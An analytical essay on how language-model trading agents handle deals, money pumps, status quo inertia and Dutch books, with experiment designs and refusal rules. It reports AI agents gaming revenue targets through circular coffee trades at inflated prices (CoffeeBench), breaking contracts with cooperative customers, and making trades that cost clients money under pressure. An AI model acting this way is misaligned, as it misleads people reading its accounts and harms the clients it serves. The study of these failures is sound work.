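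Without o3 in the test, both sellers would have had a perfect record. This makes the *TERMS-Bench* results less reassuring, because the 2026 models that almost never made a losing deal there were haggling with a script. They may be just as careful against a strong opponent (o3 never sold to itself at a loss), but finding out would require repeating the test against the best available negotiator.

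The instructions already told these sellers to calculate their gain before accepting anything. Bergemann and colleagues think o3 pressured the weaker models into irrational deals. Some sellers may instead have thought they were getting something extra. The offer tool had a field for a side offer, and the prompt encouraged agents to explore bonuses and bundles, but the scoring counted only the price. Reading the 42 transcripts would show which explanation is right.

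Training can make a weak model bargain harder. The same team trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. The models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then recovered the deals but gave up some of the surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from irrationally accepting a deal. Under a reward like that, a model could learn to trade too readily even if it didn't start out that way.

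### The second snowboard

One Project Deal participant came to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was amused that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately, but the agent lacked information about what he already had.

A better negotiator wouldn't have helped him much. Suppose the agent paid $60 for a board that would be worth $100 to someone without one. The agent would count this as a $40 gain. But if a second board is worth only $20 to him, he is $40 worse off, and he would still be $30 worse off if the agent had negotiated the price down to $50. A $100 spending limit wouldn't have stopped the purchase either, because it would also be based on what the board is worth to someone without one.

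The bike is a much milder case. If its owner would have taken $30, selling for $38 left her $8 better off than keeping it, although she missed the other $27 that Opus could have got, and the buyer saved that amount. The snowboard's seller, by contrast, may have got an ordinary price, so the buyer could lose money without anyone exploiting him.

The agent's reservation price was wrong because the agent had only a short interview to go on and couldn't ask questions later. A lie about the goods can also distort a reservation price, but nobody lied here. Asking the person "do you want this snowboard?" would have been enough to prevent the mistake, and Anthropic says in its footnotes that it doesn't think people should deploy agents under the no-consultation rule.

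Project Deal is less informative about ordinary losing deals. Participants had named minimum prices in their interviews, but Anthropic's account doesn't report how many sales fell below them. It also doesn't estimate how many purchases were, like the snowboard, of no use to the buyer. Both numbers would help in judging whether the two extra deals per Opus user were a benefit.

### Trading one book for another

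Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) later measured how well agents understood the people they traded for. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor, aiming to get everyone a summer book they would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how often the agent put two books in the same order as its owner. The agents matched their owners on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27, where guessing would match 22 or 23. That may be surprisingly good for such a short conversation, as Anthropic says, but it is a weak basis for trading.

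Suppose an agent with this accuracy gets 200 offers to swap its book for a randomly chosen one. It accepts whenever it thinks the new book is better:

| What the agent does | Owner would prefer the new book | Owner would prefer the old book |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 61 | 39 |
| Refuses | 39 | 61 |

An agent that knew its owner's ranking would accept 100 of these offers, all of them improvements. This agent also accepts 100, but 39 leave the owner with a book they like less. The harm is probably smaller than it looks, because an agent is more likely to confuse two books its owner likes about equally than to confuse the best with the worst.

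This fits Anthropic's finding that the agents traded well and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their owners. Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, and this time the experimenters had varied both. But if missing information caused most of the shortfall, a longer interview might help owners more than a stronger model would.

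Knowing more about the other side seems to be less useful. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their negotiating partners valued. The agents understood this accurately and early, but didn't reliably get better deals. They offered the partner something it wanted without consistently securing something they valued themselves. Requiring them to state what they wanted in return before each offer made individual turns look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

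Every agent in Project Swap began with a book, but counting how many kept their books would be a misleading measure of status quo inertia. The agent in the example above refuses 39 swaps that its owner would have wanted and accepts 39 that its owner would not, only because it is wrong about what its owner likes. It is neither attached to its book nor eager to trade. The participants had also brought books they wanted to be rid of, so an agent that represented its owner faithfully would have little reason to keep its book. To detect attachment, a researcher would have to score each swap against the agent's own ranking, ideally after letting the agent start with each of the two books in turn.

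## Status quo inertia, its absence, or something else

Most of the failures recorded so far have more than one possible explanation, as does an agent's refusal to swap a book. The explanations call for different remedies and imply different outcomes if someone ran a money pump on the agent.

### Six explanations for four failures

Agents have accepted first offers, given discounts on request, made losing deals and passed up good opportunities. Status quo inertia could mean that an agent clings to what it holds or to a plan such as a price list. The agent might instead have been too ready to trade, or anchored on an early number. It might also have stopped looking because further search wasn't worthwhile, or it might have lacked the information or skill to do better.

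| Explanation | Takes the first offer? | Gives discounts when asked? | Makes losing deals? | Leaves good opportunities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia about holdings | No, keeps its money | No, keeps its stock | Rarely | Yes |
| Inertia about a plan or price list | Only if the plan says so | No | Yes, if costs rise and prices don't | Yes |
| Over-readiness to trade | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anchoring | No, there is no later judgement to distort | Yes, if the customer names a low price first | Only if the number shifts the agent's own limit | Only if an early number makes a good price look bad |
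| Sensible stopping | Yes, if waiting is costly | Only if the customer would otherwise leave | No | Yes, if pursuing them is costly |
| Lack of information or skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Inertia about holdings doesn't fit the behavior in the first three columns, and it is a doubtful explanation for the one case it does fit, in which Claudius, the shopkeeper in Project Vend, passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru. Claudius didn't own the drinks, so the only holding it could have been protecting was the $15 or so they would cost, and it spent money freely on metal cubes.

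Over-readiness to trade fits everything except the Irn-Bru case, which is a serious exception because a customer proposed a trade and Claudius didn't agree to it.

A lack of information or skill could explain all four failures, but it could also explain almost any mistake. To test this explanation, someone has to name the missing information, supply it, and check whether the failure stops. The explanation fits losing deals fairly well, since GPT-4o-mini made none when it only had to compare two numbers. It fits discounts less well, since some of Andon Labs' vending agents kept giving them after the company had told them not to.

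An agent can also have the information but lack the skill to use it. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that their well-informed negotiators lacked the ability to fit single trades into a reciprocal exchange over several turns.

The four failures needn't share a cause. An agent could easily be bad at arithmetic, eager to please customers and slow to start anything that takes several steps.

### What a first-offer buyer holds

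A buyer attached to its current holding, which is money, would wait, haggle or buy nothing. An agent that pays for the first proposal gives up its money as early as possible, so inertia about holdings can't explain its behaviour.

It could be inertia about search, in which the agent treats the current offer as the status quo and looking for another as the change. The Magentic market is a poor place to check this, because paying and fetching new messages both take a deliberate step there, so neither happens if the agent does nothing.

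An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by changing what happens when the agent does nothing. In one version, new offers keep arriving until the agent pays. In the other, the agent has to request each new offer. An agent with inertia about searching would take the first offer if it had to request more, but would let them keep coming if they arrived automatically. An agent that is too ready to buy would pay at once in both versions. An agent that stops searching for good reasons would pay at once if another offer cost $5 and wait if it were free.

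### A lamp, a clock and a coin toss

A test for inertia about holdings requires an agent that already holds something. Suppose an experimenter runs the same agent many separate times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether it starts with a lamp or a clock. The experimenter then offers to swap that item for the other.

Let *q* be the share of runs in which the agent judges the clock to be better. The coin toss makes *q* the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without any bias, a share *q* of the lamp holders will swap, and so will a share 1 − *q* of the clock holders:

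*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

If the good an agent starts with doesn't affect its choice, the two trade rates add to 1, however popular either good is. For example, an agent that judges the clock better in 90% of runs will trade for it 90% of the time when given the other good, and trade it away 10% of the time when given the clock. A sum below 1 indicates inertia, meaning the agent tends to keep whichever good it was given, while a sum above 1 indicates that it trades too readily.

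| Result | Lamp holders who swap | Clock holders who swap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 54% | 46% | 1.00 |
| Inertia | 35% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Over-readiness | 80% | 75% | 1.55 |

The simplest account of the 0.65 is that the agent automatically keeps its good in 35% of runs, whichever good it has, and chooses on the merits in the other 65%. Those choices go to the clock in 35% of all runs and the lamp in 30%, so the agent prefers the clock about 54% of the time. By the same reasoning, the agent with the 1.55 swaps automatically in 55% of runs. Its remaining choices go to the clock in 25% of all runs and the lamp in 20%, a preference for the clock of about 56%. On this account, both agents slightly prefer the clock and differ mainly in whether they are biased toward keeping or swapping.

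People would probably show status quo inertia. The equations that Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted to their students' answers imply a sum of 0.83 for a choice between two options.

The sum is a net figure, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. An agent that tossed its own coin would score 1, as would one that misread its principal's tastes equally often in both directions. A score of 1 therefore rules out a net bias but doesn't show good judgement. Ties are another problem, because an agent that doesn't care which good it has can follow any habit without losing anything. A small fee for swapping would help. If lamp holders and clock holders both pay 10 cents to swap, and their swap rates still add to well over 1, the agent is giving money away.

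A habit of picking the first option would also look like inertia if the experimenter always mentioned the agent's current good first. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios and sometimes offered the same portfolio twice, as options A and B. Most of the models strongly favoured one position, and six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first.

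The number of runs matters less, because it is easy to add more. With 15 in each group, a sum of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.17 and would barely count as different from 1. With 100 in each group, the standard error would be about 0.07.

A sum below 1 doesn't by itself protect an agent from a money pump. Suppose the experimenter repeatedly offers the same agent swaps back and forth for 10 cents each, and the agent decides independently each time at the rates in the table. Over 100 offers, the over-ready agent would make about 77 swaps and lose $7.70, and the inert one would make about 32 and lose $3.20. An agent with a settled ranking would swap at most once. The experimenter should also make repeated offers within a single run to find out whether the agent reverses its own decisions.

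### Changing the default, the timing and the proposer

In the basic test, the agent keeps its good unless it agrees to swap. A variant could count silence as acceptance, so the swap goes ahead unless the agent objects. An agent attached to its lamp will object, and the sum will stay near 0.65. A passive agent will keep its good in the basic test but lose it in the variant, where the sum might jump to 1.35.

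*CogBias* (2026) follows psychology in separating status quo bias from omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. In the basic test, both would lead an agent to keep what it has, but if silence counts as accepting the trade, omission bias would lead it to give the good up.

How often a model follows a default may depend on how the experimenter words it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave models a pre-filled answer in two group games. Models followed it less when it was worded as a permission and more when it was worded as an instruction, and the wording had a larger effect than the choice of model. A test with only one phrasing would therefore reveal little about the model.

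The timing of offers can separate attachment from inertia about search. Give an agent one of four goods at random, then offer it the other three, either all together or one at a time in random order. With all of them in view, an agent that can compare should choose its favourite. When offers come in turn, the chance that a new good is the best so far is 1/2 for the first offer, 1/3 for the next and 1/4 for the last. The patterns to look for are therefore:

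| Agent | Swaps at first offer | At second | At third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only improvements | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Attached to its holding | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Takes the first offer and stops looking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-ready to trade | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Presenting all the offers together tests whether the agent can tell which good is best. If it picks its favourite in that version but takes the first offer when they come one at a time, an inability to identify the best good can't explain why it took the first offer.

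The proposer could be a customer asking for a swap or a neutral program announcing that one is available. If the sum is 1.55 with the customer and 1.01 with the program, the agent is trying to please the customer rather than to trade. A customer who wants the lamp may know something about its value, so a careful agent should be warier of the customer than of a program that offers swaps at random. A higher trade rate with the customer would therefore be even stronger evidence that the agent is trying to please.

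Even without changing the proposer, a request can become much more persuasive. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a simulated UBS, the Swiss bank, sent a trading agent requests to trade in a particular direction. Some of those trades could trigger clients' stop-loss orders, which close a position once the price reaches a set level, and cost the clients money. The trading instructions were the same throughout, but the framing varied:

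| Framing of the request | Agent went along | Clients' total losses |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3 of 60 (5%) | $0.76 million |
| Gain | 6 of 60 (10%) | $1.21 million |
| Credit | 11 of 60 (18%) | $1.27 million |
| Loss | 15 of 60 (25%) | $1.77 million |
| Blame | 20 of 60 (33%) | $2.81 million |

The clients lost money here, not the agent, so this did not test whether the agent could be cheated. If the customer's message were warmer or more reproachful than the program's, an experiment would measure the effect of the message as well as that of the proposer.

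### The nearest thing to a swap experiment

No published experiment seems to have run the swap test in both directions on language-model agents. The closest is a single trade offer in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025). A language model playing a member of the Aché, a hunter-gatherer people of Paraguay, was given a guava fruit and refused to exchange it for palm pith. The paper presents this as a demonstration of its method and reports neither a trade rate nor a run that began with palm pith, so the agent may simply have preferred guava.

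*Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked models which other person, if anyone, they would like to swap bundles of goods with, but didn't reverse who owned what. Its classification of the answers is still useful because it separates swaps that benefit only the model, swaps that leave neither side worse off, and swaps that benefit the other person but leave the model worse off. An agent that knowingly made the last kind of swap would be giving a gift, but would look too willing to trade in the lamp-and-clock test.

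Researchers have more often tested models for the endowment effect by asking for prices than by having them exchange goods. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes both methods and uses prices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also used prices. They asked models what they would accept for an object they owned and what they would pay for it if they didn't own it. Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, gave a lower selling price than buying price, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Other reasoning models showed similar trends, and rewording the task didn't remove the reversal.

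An agent that acted on such prices would be easy to exploit. If it sold a mug for $4 and would pay $5 to get it back, two trades would leave it with the same mug and $1 less. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may make models default to fair prices instead of looking after their own interests. They also found little sign in Qwen3-4B of loss aversion, the usual explanation for people's attachment to their mugs.

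This is the most direct evidence against inertia about holdings, but it comes from answers to hypothetical questions. A model might name a modest selling price because that sounds polite, yet still refuse to buy the mug back for more. The finding also may not hold for other models. Across ten experiments, Etminanrad, Gonçalves and Santos (2025) found that language models weakened some human biases, amplified others and reversed a few, and that answers to the same prompt varied between models and over time.

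### Cycles, reversals and sure-loss bets

There is one report of an actual money pump. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) mentions that Chadwick and colleagues built money pumps from language models' circular preferences in 2025, but doesn't give the number of trades or the size of the losses. Otherwise, researchers have mostly looked for the inconsistencies that would make a pump possible.

Circular preferences seem to be uncommon. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between pairs of cards in Dominion, a game in which players build up a deck. They counted the cycles in each model's preferences over 50 random sets of six cards, and GPT-4 had far fewer than GPT-3.5. When the researchers showed GPT-4 one of its cycles and asked whether it wanted to remove the cycle, it always did. However, they didn't offer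 it any trades, and someone trying to exploit it would be unlikely to point out the cycle first.

The newer models that Buchanan and Foster tested were also fairly consistent. On a transitivity index where 1 means no cycles, the 12 models scored between 0.857 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 1 (four models). But Buchanan and Foster averaged each choice over two orders of presentation to cancel out position bias, whereas an exploiter can list the options in whichever order suits it. They find that order matters only when two options are nearly tied, but a money pump that charges small fees can work with near-ties.

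Inconsistency is more common when models switch between choosing and pricing. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each chose between a gamble with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. In separate sessions, each model named a selling price for each gamble. The models' choices were inconsistent with their prices 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

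The disagreements between the model's choices and its prices mostly run in one direction, so they aren't mere noise. Two coin tosses would disagree 50% of the time, close to the model's 48.4%, but their disagreements would split evenly between the two directions. In 38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points, the model chose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the risky one. An exploiter can profit from this pattern. Suppose the agent holds the risky gamble, which it prices at $8, and prices the safe one at $7. The exploiter swaps the safe gamble for the risky one, buys the safe one back for $7, and sells the risky one back for $8. The agent has its original gamble again and is $1 poorer.

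This assumes that the agent would pay as much for the risky gamble as it would sell it for, and that it would make all three trades in one session. The experiment tested neither assumption, because every question went to a fresh copy of the model.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own stated probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. It is the betting counterpart of a money pump, which uses swaps. Rabinowicz treats the two together because in both, a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent can guarantee the agent a loss.

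*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated the largest such loss for 15 models from their forecasts of stock returns. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a return would fall in a lower range, 38.33% for the range just above, and 81.67% for either. The last figure should have been 78.33%. Someone who bets a third of a dollar on each narrow range and a third of a dollar against the combined one makes about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

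The average guaranteed profit on $100 of stakes ranged from 21 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to $19.94 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise this profit tenfold. No model placed a bet, and Andrews and Sarkar call the profit a measure of incoherence rather than a financial return. An agent that declined every bet would lose nothing, even if its probabilities were incoherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes an adversary that searches for losing sets of bets, so that models can be trained to avoid them.

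*CoffeeBench* (2026) is a rare case of agents trading in a circle. Two simulated coffee roasters each had a revenue target. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 of revenue and ended up with as much coffee and money as before. When GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and a different model ran the other, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused such trades in all three of its runs, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted them in most of theirs.

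Neither roaster cheated the other, and both knew what the trade was for, so only people reading the accounts could have been misled. Still, both roasters were willing to trade in a circle. An agent whose target rewards turnover may accept trades that leave it no better off, and a third party who charged a fee on each trade would have a working money pump.

### Three rules for saying no

Three simple rules would each prevent some of the recorded losses. The first sets a price limit, either a floor that keeps a selling agent from going below cost or a cap on what a buying agent can pay. The second has the agent keep what it holds unless an offer is strictly better for its principal. The third makes the agent wait for several offers before choosing.

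| Recorded failure | Price floor or cap | Keep unless strictly better | Wait for several offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for the first proposal | No help if the price is within the cap | No help if the meal is worth more than its price | Prevents the loss, if later offers are better |
| Discount codes passed round the office | No help if sales stay above cost | No help, for the same reason | Little help |
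| Metal cubes sold below cost | Prevents it | Prevents it, if the agent knows the cost | Little help |
| Drinks bought at $2.40 to resell at $2.50 | No help | No help | Prevents it, if another supplier is cheaper |
| A second, identical snowboard | No help | Prevents it, if the agent knows about the first | No help |
| $100 for Irn-Bru turned down | No help | No help | Delays the sale |

In a simple sale, the price floor and the "strictly better" rule have nearly the same effect. Neither stops a discount that leaves the price above cost. To stop such discounts, the floor would have to be at the full price, and the seller would then lose customers who won't pay that much.

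A price floor set at cost can also block good sales. If a sandwich cost $3 and the shop will have to throw it away tonight, the shop's reservation price has fallen to zero, so selling it for $1 is better than keeping it, but the floor is still $3.

Of the two rules, only the "strictly better" rule applies when the agent swaps goods, because a price floor requires a price. It blocks the egg-and-album pump at the first swap, but not the circular pump, where every swap looks like an improvement. Waiting may help more against that one, because an agent that has seen all the offers can plan ahead.

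An agent that follows the "strictly better" rule misses every good series of trades that passes through something it can't rank or likes less, such as the anchovy pizza on the way to pepperoni. The rule would also make the agent look inert in the lamp-and-clock test. If it couldn't rank the two goods in 35% of runs, it would keep what it had in those runs, and the trade rates would add to 0.65. Its principal would have lost nothing, so a low sum is weaker evidence of a harmful bias than a high sum when trades carry a fee.

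A buyer who waits to compare offers can lose the ones that expire. Take a shopper who values a meal at $22, in a market where prices are spread evenly from $10 to $20. Taking the first offer gives her an average surplus of $7, and choosing the cheapest of three gives her $9.50. Waiting is better unless it carries more than about a 26% chance of leaving her with no meal. The risk is well below that for a restaurant order, but perhaps not for a second-hand bike that several people want.

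These rules can only make an agent refuse or delay, so they would not have helped Claudius sell the Irn-Bru. To do that, it needed to find a supplier and agree to the sale.

### Can an agreeable agent be trusted to refuse?

The argument for relying on language-model agents to refuse the first swap of a money pump is based on their recent record of turning down bad deals.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents made supply contracts with an opponent that broke them immediately. The agents retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games, and kept to a contract that was being used against them in 0% to 22.2%. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned their profits partly by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer, which they did in up to 42% of games. All 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models scored perfectly on rejecting portfolios that offered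 a lower return at higher risk. These results are consistent with how rarely the strongest models of 2026 make losing deals.

An agent that is good at rejecting bad portfolios can still be exploited by a money pump, because no single offer has to be plainly worse than what the agent already has. Retaliating against cheaters doesn't help either, since the exploiter keeps every promise it makes.

There is also evidence that models are agreeable. Tak and colleagues' models priced their possessions too low, whereas people price theirs too high. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, reports that language models are more susceptible than people to nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. An exploiter can also ask more than once. At the 5% rate for neutral requests in *A Push Down the Mountain*, an agent that received six independent requests would go along at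 least once about 26% of the time. At the 33% rate for requests that used blame, it would go along at least once about 91% of the time.

An agent could try to protect itself by adopting a plan and sticking to it. *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that this defence runs into problems when spelled out in detail. A more practical objection is that language-model agents may not stick to the plan, as with Claudius's short-lived ban on discount codes.

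The refusal defence therefore can't be assumed for agents that tend to agree. Some models may well have it, as Sonnet 5.5's refusals in *CoffeeBench* suggest, but three runs are too few to rely on, and whichever model the agent runs on next month may behave differently.

Software can refuse some trades instead. It could keep a ledger of the agent's past holdings and block any swap that would give the agent back something it used to have and leave it with less money than it had then. In the egg-and-album pump, this would block the last swap, as would Thornley's rule about options already turned down. In the pump that runs from A to C to B and back, the agent would still lose $2 getting to B, so the software would also need to limit fees.

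A ledger like this would also stop a shop from restocking a fan for $25 in July after selling its last one for $20 in May, even if customers would now pay $35. A shopkeeper would therefore need an exemption for goods it buys to resell. That exemption would also cover the metal cubes, so the shop would still need the price floor.
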